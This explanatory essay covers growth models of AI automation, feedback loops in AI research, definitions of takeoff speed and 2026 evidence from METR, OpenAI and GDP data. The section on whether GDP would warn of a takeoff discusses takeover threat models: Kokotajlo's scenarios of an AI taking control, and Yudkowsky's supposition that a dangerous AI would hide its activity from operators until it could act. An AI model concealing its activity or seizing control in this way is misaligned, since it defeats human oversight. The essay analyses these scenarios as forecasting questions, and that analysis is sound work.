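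Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not (33–66%) if AI arrives that can do nearly all human work, and they considered anything below 20% unreasonably low. Their estimates for the nine objections would imply a lower probability if the objections were independent. With a 20% chance that each of the five larger objections succeeds and a 5% chance for each of the four smaller ones, the probability that none succeeds is only 27%. They argued that the objections tend to succeed or fail together, since very capable AI would help people overcome most bottlenecks. This is reasonable, but it means that nearly half of their probability depends on a judgement about how powerful intelligence is, which isn't derived from any growth model.

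### Full automation across growth models

Trammell and Korinek put the main growth models into one framework to see which conclusions hold across models. The results depend on whether AI automates production, research or both.

| What AI automates | Further condition | Effect on long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | No limit from natural resources | The growth rate itself grows exponentially |
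| Production | Natural resources keep a fixed share of income | Faster but steady |
| Research | Ideas get harder to find as fast as in the economy as a whole | Somewhat faster |
| Research | Ideas get harder to find only slowly | Hyperbolic |
| Research | New inventions quickly destroy the profits from older ones | Could rise or fall |
| Both | Most cases | Hyperbolic |

Automating production raises growth in every version of the model, even with fixed resources. If those resources receive 5% of income, full automation raises capital's share from 33% to 95%. Long-run output growth is then 20 times the growth rate of technology, up from 1.5 times. If technology improves 1% a year, output grows 20% a year. If resources were harder to replace, their share of income would rise and growth would eventually slow, but only after a substantial period of acceleration.

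Research is less certain because invention has to be profitable. If new products arrive too quickly, inventors have too little time to earn back their costs, and investment in research stops rising. In such models, the number of researchers isn't what limits growth, so adding millions of AI researchers might change little. There may also be limits on how much research can happen in parallel, although these may restrict AI researchers less than human ones.

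Full automation doesn't require a sudden advance in AI. If machines that can do all work are possible at any price, steadily rising wages will eventually make them worth building. Trammell and Korinek therefore think rapid growth will probably come at some point, even if not soon.

### No acceleration or a slower one

Three of the objections could rule out any lasting acceleration: people might choose leisure over more output, demand might move to work only people can do, or competition might make faster invention unprofitable. Each depends on a strong assumption holding indefinitely. Weak links, the cost of replacing equipment, regulation and the time it takes to build power stations mainly limit how fast growth could rise. Charles Jones, Tonetti and Hammond all expect AI to raise growth, but disagree with Davidson about how much and how soon.

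Whether growth counts as explosive depends greatly on how quickly automation raises output. If automation multiplies output 14-fold in ten years, growth averages 30% a year. The same gain spread over 20 years averages 14%, over 40 years 7%, and over 80 years little more than 3%, close to the world's current growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu note that output could grow even 10,000-fold over 80 years without ever growing explosively, at an average of about 12% a year.

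## Feedback loops when AI does the research

In Kremer's model the feedback depended on food and births, and in Davidson's 2021 report it depended on the whole economy, which had to produce and sell enough to pay for machine workers. The loop in AI research is shorter. If a company finds an algorithm that lets the same chips do twice as much AI work, it immediately has twice as many AI researchers, without first having to produce or sell more goods. The loop could therefore speed up inside a single company while world output kept growing at about 3% a year.

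Solomonoff, Yudkowsky and Moravec described such loops in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly driven by faster chips rather than better algorithms. More recent models also account for growth economists' later discovery that ideas get harder to find.

### The condition for acceleration

The starting point is Charles Jones's rule for the production of ideas, in a slightly fuller form than before:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

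Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research one unit of computing power can do, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and equals 1 − φ in the earlier notation.

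Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δ·L^λ·A^(−β). Suppose the number of human researchers doubles and then stays constant. The growth rate jumps by a factor of 2^λ, then falls as the easier ideas run out. When it returns to its old level, A has risen by a factor of 2^(λ/β). Each doubling of research labour therefore yields λ/β doublings of efficiency.

Now let AI do all the research. The amount of labour is the number of chips, C, times the efficiency of the software that runs on them, so L = C·A. As Ord shows, putting this into the rule gives

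dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

With a fixed stock of chips, this is the familiar equation with scale exponent B = λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, meaning that doubling research labour more than doubles efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the AI workforce, which achieves the next doubling in less time.

The table sets λ at 0.6 and assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

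| Doubling of efficiency | Time it takes if β = 0.4 | Time it takes if β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| 5th | 6.9 months | 21 months |
| 10th | 3.4 months | 3.5 years |
| 20th | 26 days | 14 years |

If β is 0.4, doubling labour produces 1.5 doublings of efficiency, and the formula reaches infinity after 7.7 years. If β is 0.8, doubling labour produces only 0.75 of a doubling, and the twentieth doubling comes after a century.

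Progress below the threshold can still be fast because companies keep buying chips. If the stock of chips doubled every year, efficiency in the right-hand column would eventually double three times a year. Doubling the number of human researchers every year would produce only 0.75 doublings a year.

The equation leaves out the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas. Even a company with unlimited AI researchers would have to wait for chips to run experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If the computing available for experiments is fixed, λ is 0.55, and growth accelerates only if β is below 0.55.

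Ord points out that the model describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, since A counts only how much work the AI does. Measuring labour avoids having to find a unit for intelligence. It also makes the model something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could work on making their successors smarter as well as cheaper.

### Measuring takeoff by tasks

Davidson built this feedback into a forecast in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He defined takeoff as the period from when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily do all of them. "Readily" means that businesses could profitably hand a task over to AI within about a year if they made it a priority.

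The model converts this gap in ability into a gap in effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Using ten times as many chips raises effective compute tenfold, as does using algorithms that need a tenth as many chips. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them.

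How long the crossing takes depends on how quickly effective compute grows. At tenfold a year, a 10,000-fold gap takes four years. If AI systems that can already do much of the research raise that to thirtyfold, it takes 2.7. Davidson's simulation included both rising investment by people and the growing contribution of AI, and its median was about three years. His own probabilities were spread widely around that figure:

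| Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | about 10% |
| Under 1 year | about 25% |
| Under 3 years | about 50% |
| Under 10 years | about 80% |

Christiano's definition requires world output to double twice, while Davidson's depends on what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. A three-year takeoff by Davidson's definition could therefore be slow or fast by Christiano's. Davidson's measure is also harder to observe, since no statistical office counts the tasks that AI could readily perform.

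The 10,000-fold gap is the weakest part of the model, because nobody has trained an AI at the far end of it. At the same pace, a hundredfold gap would take a year and a half to cross, and a millionfold gap four and a half years. The model is more useful for showing what a forecaster has to estimate than for its three-year figure.

### Several kinds of research at once

AI could improve chips as well as software. Better chips, and anything that makes chips cheaper to produce, also let a company run more AI researchers. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors whose discoveries raise one another's productivity, and ask when growth across the whole network becomes explosive.

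A version with only two sectors shows how the condition works. Let r be the number of doublings that one doubling of research labour buys in a sector, and let f be the share of that sector's research that AI does, while a constant number of people do the rest. If AI labour doubles, research labour in the sector rises by f doublings, and its technology by f × r. The supply of AI labour depends on software and chips together, so growth accelerates if

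(f × r for software) + (f × r for chips) > 1

If r is 0.8 for software, software research alone falls short of the threshold even with full automation, and progress slows. For chips, Davidson's 2021 report cited a φ of 0.8. That makes β 0.2, so if λ is 1, a doubling of research produces five doublings of performance. If AI did just 5% of chip research, that sector would contribute 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, bringing the total to 1.05, above the threshold of 1. Two loops that would each fade separately can thus accelerate together. With more sectors and an uneven pattern of links, the largest eigenvalue of the table of links replaces the sum and must exceed 1.

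In the simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. They calibrated the returns to research to historical data but assumed both levels of automation, so the simulation does not predict when AI will be able to do all software research. It does suggest that explosive growth could begin before robots run the chip factories.

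How much the 5% contributes depends on how the tasks fit together. In the two-sector formula, abundant AI labour can make up for a shortage of people elsewhere in the same field. If chip research consists of weak links, automating 5% of it would speed it up only slightly. The figures for returns also come from research by people, and Hammond's doubt that they would hold for millions of AI researchers applies here too.

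### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

The six-year singularity also depends on the form of the equation. When growth is proportional to a power of A, any acceleration leads to infinity in finite time. Ord's paper shows that this result comes mostly from the mathematics rather than from AI.

Moravec had already found a borderline equation whose solution accelerates forever but stays finite at every point in time. Ord suggests how AI research might produce this kind of growth. If AI researchers learn a little from one another, so that each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of their number, then dA/dt is proportional to A·log(A) and growth is doubly exponential. Ord admits that this is a narrow case, since small changes in the returns to research would produce a different growth pattern.

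The length of each round of research matters more, because a singularity requires it to shrink towards zero. With rounds of fixed length, growth can still be faster than exponential. Suppose each new generation of AI takes three months and raises efficiency from A to A + A². Starting from 1, efficiency goes to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 at the end of the year. If efficiency instead grows continuously, at a rate of A² per three months, it reaches infinity after three months.

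Ord therefore expects any explosion to go through phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human researchers. The growth rate then climbs as AI shortens each round of improvement. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again but much faster, and it eventually levels off as the room for improvement runs out. Some rounds are already very short, such as an AI rewriting the instructions and tools it works with, but Ord thinks these improvements would soon stop if the model itself stayed the same. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades.

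His results imply that a singularity would be hard to recognise. If some measure of AI grew 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, many readers would think the growth was hyperbolic. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow about 310-fold in a year but would still be finite at every date. Since a singularity depends on what happens at all later levels of A, measurements over a limited range can be evidence for one but can't confirm it or rule it out.

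The choice of measure can also mislead. A system's average time before making a mistake goes to infinity when its accuracy reaches 100%, even if it has only mastered a narrow set of tasks. Ord thinks the same could happen to METR's time horizon, a popular measure based on the length of the software tasks that AI can complete.

The feedback could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would take only a year.

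### Anthropic's progress

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, looking for this feedback. It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The figure comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. That lower figure might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that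 its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

Faster progress alone does not show a feedback loop, because a company can also speed up by spending more. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

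Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, worked out what such an acceleration would require. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backwards from the doubled pace:

- Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must do so perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
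- Algorithms in turn come from labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have become four to nine times as productive.
- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the figure has to be higher still, maybe tenfold.

Anthropic's employees informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold. The agreement is encouraging but not very strong, because people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them and Cotra's figure could easily be off by a factor of two. Her last step, which matters most for the theory, is that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, so a year at double speed would already require a working feedback loop. She also warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

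Tadepalli disputes the premise that labour caused nearly all of the acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the rate of software progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if experimental computing stays fixed, but only twice as much if computing rises in proportion. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. His argument concerns the computing used for research, so it doesn't conflict with METR's finding about training compute. But he infers what Anthropic did from its incentives.

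A rival explanation gives AI's help almost no role. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began that year, notes that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. These learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Nobody credited that acceleration to AI doing the research, since the AI agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's models didn't accelerate this way in 2024 but did in late 2025, so the company may have got the same one-time benefit later.

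Of the two explanations, a new training method produces one lasting increase in speed, whereas a loop above the threshold keeps increasing it. The data are far too coarse to tell these apart yet. In the table of doublings above, the growth rate after one doubling is 15% higher on the accelerating side and 13% lower on the slowing side. METR's interval for the speed-up, 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to show either change.

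METR's study is therefore decent evidence that AI speeds up AI research, which is one half of the loop. It doesn't show that λ exceeds β. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but that isn't a measurement either.

Anthropic's safety policy does not require one. Cotra describes its threshold for dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with the speedup plausibly due to AI. She read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already passed an earlier warning threshold. Cotra also quotes an early November securities filing in which Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

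### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A larger jump appears in data that OpenAI published in November. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

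This does not mean that OpenAI's models were improving seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example in which this omission matters a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but scored 127 and 149 for capability.

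The broader capability indices show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. On 5 December, METR researchers proposed as a hypothesis that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, a model could predict text much better without improving as much on tasks where it can reason at length.

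The timing also fits an explanation without feedback. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem. OpenAI could then apply all the delayed improvements and use the chips it had accumulated. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The loss began to fall faster at almost exactly that time.

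A backlog can be used only once, so if gw is right, the loss should return to a slower decline, whereas a strong feedback loop would keep it falling quickly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of discoveries in training algorithms, made partly with AI, could come as early as 2027. If so, most of AI's effect on pretraining was still to come when the loss began falling faster in February.

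## Whether GDP would show a takeoff in time

Benchmark scores and training records show the acceleration inside AI companies, but Christiano defines a slow takeoff by world output (GWP), which must double over four years before it first doubles in one. In that case, governments would have years of unmistakable warning from statistics on gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. The warning is useful only if it comes while people can still act on it.

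### Losing control before growth accelerates

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI Impacts' search for past doublings, argued that AI forecasters relied too much on GDP. He thought they should care most about the "point of no return", the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That day could come long before an AI does any visible harm, perhaps when a company releases a dangerous system or finishes training it.

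Faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of AI, but different abilities could cause them, with different delays. To raise world growth to 9% a year, roughly the level Kokotajlo would call a noticeable acceleration, AI has to spread through much of the world economy. To take control, an AI only has to overcome the people who could stop it. Kokotajlo saw no particular reason for the two to happen together. In two of his scenarios, the economic measure gives the wrong impression of the takeoff:

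- Businesses need years to adopt each new AI system. Profitable products and a few alarming incidents have already frightened everyone by the time an AI can take control, so the takeoff is gradual in most ways that matter for safety. But the AI takes control before those products have spread, and growth goes from 3% a year to 300%. By Christiano's definition, this is a fast takeoff.
- A government requisitions the major computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is too expensive to change the economy much, but clever enough to neutralise its opponents. People lose control quickly, while high costs and a shortage of chips hold growth back enough for a four-year doubling to come first. By Christiano's definition, this is a slow takeoff.

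Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and he thought it was already fairly clear whose culture would prevail. Yet world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend, and growth did not rise much until around 1850.

He warned against relying heavily on this comparison, and the conquests, which took two centuries, were not much like a sudden loss of control. But the case does illustrate a basic limitation of GWP. It measures how much the world produces, not who controls it, so it need not rise when one group takes over an economy.

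Christiano told Kokotajlo that he still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. He thought AI products would take much less time to develop than earlier technologies, so companies could use one system in the months or years before a much better one appeared. That is plausible for software, but less so for products that need a new factory or a licence. A reader made the opposite point, that the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer all required costly restructuring, which can reduce output at first.

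Kokotajlo showed that control could be lost before growth accelerates, but he did not show how likely that is, and he called his arguments inconclusive. They are still reason enough not to rely on GDP alone for warning of a takeoff.

### How long a fast sector stays hidden

Growth statistics can also be late to show a takeoff when people adopt AI quickly. Suppose AI produces 1% of world output and its output doubles every year, while the rest of the economy grows 3% a year.

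| Year | AI's share of output at the end of the year | World growth during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 6.9% | 6.6% |
| 4 | 12.6% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| 6 | 35.1% | 24.1% |
| 7 | 51.2% | 37.1% |

In the first two years, world growth would stay below the rates of 5% or more it reached in the 1960s, and economists could still attribute the increase to a good harvest or a recovery from a recession. By the fourth year the change would be obvious, and three years later AI would produce half of all output. If AI started at 0.1% of output instead, the same sequence would begin about three years later, after a period in which AI had almost no visible effect on total output.

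This path counts as a slow takeoff because world output doubles over four years by the end of year seven and never doubles in a single year. Christiano later worked out that the result depends on whether AI output grows more or less than about threefold a year. If AI output triples each year, world output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the preceding four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to the human level, so world output had only just doubled in that period.

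He thought AI output was growing faster than threefold a year, and raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%. Most of the increase was for scenarios near the boundary between slow and fast takeoff, and he put the chance of a truly abrupt jump below 10%. He expected people and AI to produce more together than separately, which would make the benefits arrive earlier and slow the takeoff.

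### Ordinary growth until a sudden end

Yudkowsky's forecast that growth would stay near 5% a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone assumes that GDP would give no warning. In his 2021 debate with Christiano, he described world output as tending to return to its trend whatever happens to individual technologies. An AI that could build its own advanced machinery could depart from that trend with nothing to pull it back.

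In Yudkowsky's example, the company that builds the decisive AI could use the same technology to make a car that drives itself perfectly, but the world would end a few years before regulators approved the car. He also thought that a dangerous AI able to hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would wait until it could hide everything before doing anything suspicious, so there would be no partial takeover to observe.

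Christiano proposed testing whether world output would grow 10% in some year before any catastrophe. He thought it very likely would, though perhaps too late to be of much use. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, but agreed that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look like the start of Christiano's scenario. In the table above, growth passes 10% in the fifth year. When Yudkowsky asked what they could observe early if his own view were right, neither found a good answer. Ordinary growth is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because almost everyone else also predicted it for these years.

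*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) turns several forecasts into paths for world output. Its version of Yudkowsky's forecast has the same growth until 2030 as its baseline scenario for artificial general intelligence, so until then, anyone watching only GDP could not tell which of the two was happening.

Output could also double in four years without very capable AI. Yudkowsky imagined crude language models persuading voters in rich countries to open their borders and permit more housing. Those changes might double world output, and satisfy Christiano's definition, before anyone had built a dangerous AI.

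People who are far less worried about a takeover also expect AI to have little effect on GDP for a long time. The economist Eli Dourado has argued that regulation holds back productivity in housing, energy, transport and health care, and that smarter software does little to change this. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect adoption to lag invention by decades wherever mistakes are dangerous.

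In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) keep this view while expecting AI to continue improving quickly. They think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than AI's abilities will. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They treat such obstacles as problems to work on, and ask whether computer simulation or different rules could speed up drug testing.

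Kapoor and Yudkowsky thus make nearly the same prediction about GDP but draw opposite conclusions from it. Kapoor and his co-authors think slow adoption gives institutions time to adapt. Yudkowsky thinks it hides the danger, because an AI taking control would not wait for approval. Growth figures can't settle the disagreement, which is over what an AI could do outside the economy's normal channels.

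### Growth figures in late 2026

The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund both forecast 2026 world growth that looks ordinary. Their forecasts differ by 0.6 percentage points, more than half of what the AI sector in the example adds in its first year.

American output rose at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). But quarterly growth swings widely. A chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows 0.1% at the start of 2025, 4% in the next quarter and 0.2% at the end of the year. Over the four quarters to September 2026, the economy grew only about 2.2%.

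Revisions to GDP growth are also large. The Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4%, nearly a percentage point below its later figure. Its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.5%, and the Bureau raised that to 2.2% a few months later. Either revision is about as large as the contribution to growth from an AI sector that makes up 1% of the economy and doubles in a year.

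AI is certainly affecting the American figures, but mostly through investment in building it. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton writes that AI investment made a big contribution to growth, but imports made the net effect more modest. The main change from the previous quarter was that companies produced more goods they had not yet sold. Hamilton was writing about the first estimate of growth, 3.4%, which is close to the average of 3.1% since 1947.

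Spending on imported equipment does not add to a country's GDP. If a company spends $10 billion on an American data centre, including $7 billion on foreign chips and equipment, investment rises by $10 billion, but statisticians subtract the imports, so American GDP rises by $3 billion. World output rises by the full $10 billion, because another country produced the chips and equipment. Both increases come when the company builds the data centre, whether or not its AI ever does useful work.

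Construction also raises the growth rate only while spending keeps increasing. In a world economy of $100 trillion, a steady $1 trillion a year on data centres adds nothing to growth after the first year. Spending would have to rise by at least another $1 trillion each year to keep adding a percentage point to growth. Yudkowsky accepted in 2021 that heavy spending on AI could raise world output by hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so a building boom does not contradict his view.

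### Acceleration outside the growth figures

If GDP is too broad to show AI's early effects, narrower records may show them. In August 2026 METR collected public counts of discoveries and looked for changes in their pace. The clearest acceleration was in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit.

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | In 2026, up to | Yearly pace compared with 2025 |
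|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times |
| cURL, which transfers files | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8 times |
| Firefox, a web browser | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft's products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times |

AI found many of the flaws in the first two programs, but only 11% of the new Firefox entries and 1.3% of Microsoft's mention AI. Some of the increase may come from people spending more on the search. The number of flaws that attackers exploited rose much less.

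Mathematics had probably accelerated as well. Researchers posted 377 papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, in January and 743 in July. Paper counts are a poor measure of quality, so METR also checked five well-known lists of open problems and found three problems that AI had helped to solve in 2026.

METR found no clear acceleration in seven public records of how algorithms have improved. The chess program Stockfish, for example, had gained around 50 rating points a year since 2013 and was still improving at about that pace. The feedback loop in AI research depends on better algorithms, so this is some evidence against a broad acceleration. But AI companies keep many of their algorithms secret, and METR later found faster progress inside Anthropic.

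These records show that AI can speed up a field several-fold without any visible effect on GDP. Theorems and fixes to free software have no price. The fields in which AI advanced most are also those where answers are easy to check. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between such tasks and open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. If the gap persists, discoveries could keep multiplying for some time before they change how most people work.

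### What economists and AI experts expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public about American growth for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour. Only about 3% of the experts invited completed it, so the researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and continent to match those invited.

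Everyone forecast average yearly growth for the five years leading up to 2030 and the five years leading up to 2050. They then repeated the forecasts assuming rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The table gives the median forecasts.

| Group | 2030 | 2030 if progress is rapid | 2050 | 2050 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
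| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Forecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance. The survey closed before most of this year's advances, so that estimate is probably more out of date than the growth forecasts that assume rapid progress.

The forecasts for 2030 could fit a sharp rise in growth at the end of the decade, because four years of 2.5% growth followed by one year of 8% would average 3.6%. Averaging does not explain the forecasts for 2050, when such AI would have existed for about twenty years. The median economist still expected growth of only 3.5%, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%, whereas Davidson thought AI that could replace workers would probably bring growth above 30%.

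The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports the economists' reasons, which included the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, the time needed to build power stations, and the fact that no rich country has sustained double-digit growth. Most of these are reasons for delay, so they are more convincing for 2030 than for 2050. Karger and colleagues also found that the experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. Even strong evidence that AI is improving faster therefore might not make their growth forecasts converge.

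### The earliest an observer could know

Even an observer who watched AI research directly instead of GDP would need time to recognise an explosion. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate how much time in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. In their model, AI software improves through separate ideas that arrive at random moments, and each idea raises the software's capability by the same percentage. Growth is exponential if ideas keep arriving at the same average rate, whereas in an explosion each idea makes the next one arrive slightly sooner on average.

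The two cases look alike at first because random gaps between ideas hide a small change in their average. Let ℓ be the proportional increase in the arrival rate after each idea. After k ideas the rate has risen by about k·ℓ, and the evidence from the next gap is proportional to the square of that. Adding up the evidence from n gaps gives roughly n³ℓ²/3, so the number of ideas needed is

n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3)

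where z is 1.645 for an observer who accepts a 5% chance of error in either direction. Because of the cube, later ideas are far more informative than early ones.

For illustration, Li and colleagues use a scale exponent B of 0.39 and software that initially doubles about every four and a half months, which puts the singularity roughly 17 months away. Applying the formula to these numbers gives:

| Improvement from each idea | Ideas needed | Improvement in software by then | Average time taken | Average time left |
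|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 600 | 1.8-fold | 3½ months | 13 months |
| 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6½ months | 10 months |
| 10% | 29 | 16-fold | 11 months | 6 months |

An observer gets an earlier warning from many small ideas than from a few large ones. If each idea is worth 10%, two-thirds of the time has passed before the observer can be reasonably sure.

Real observers would do worse than the one in the model, who sees every idea as it arrives and knows the original rate and exactly how much each idea would raise it in an explosion. Outsiders see papers and new products, often months late, and have to decide what counts as an idea. In October, for example, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts and withdrew three the next day because of an error.

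As the singularity approaches, uncertainty about its date shrinks only in proportion to the time left. With ideas worth 10%, the standard deviation of the time left is always about 14% of its average, which is more than two months when 17 months remain and four days when one month remains. If the observer isn't sure that B is well above zero, the expected wait becomes infinite, even though every positive B eventually leads to a singularity.

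Li and colleagues say that their numbers are not forecasts. They also show that with any fixed delay before a new idea speeds up research, growth still accelerates but does not reach a singularity. Ord found much the same for rounds of research with a minimum length. Detecting a takeoff takes months even with perfect data on AI research. GDP would show it later, because AI needs time to spread through the economy, and less clearly, because GDP also includes noise from everything else people produce.

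### The 2018 definition today

World output has not yet doubled within a four-year period and is far from doing so. If it grows 3% this year, it would have to grow 25% a year from 2027 to 2029 to complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2029. If a one-year doubling begins before then, the takeoff will almost certainly be fast by Christiano's definition.

People debating online this year disagreed about whether a takeoff had begun. One thought it had, because AI was already speeding up programming and mathematics, though it remained weak at other things. Another replied that there had been no doublings and no visible effect on world output, so there was hardly any evidence yet about the speed of a takeoff. If one had begun, this person added, Christiano would call it fast, because the world was clearly not transformed.

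Today's GDP figures show that AI has not yet transformed the world economy. They can't show whether it will do so gradually, because Christiano's path, Yudkowsky's and Kapoor's all start with a period of ordinary growth. AI's share of output, and how fast that share is growing, would be more informative than total GDP. An AI sector that made up 5% of output would point to a slow takeoff if it were doubling every year, and to a fast one if it were growing fivefold a year. In either case, the latest annual growth figure for the whole economy could still look normal for a time.
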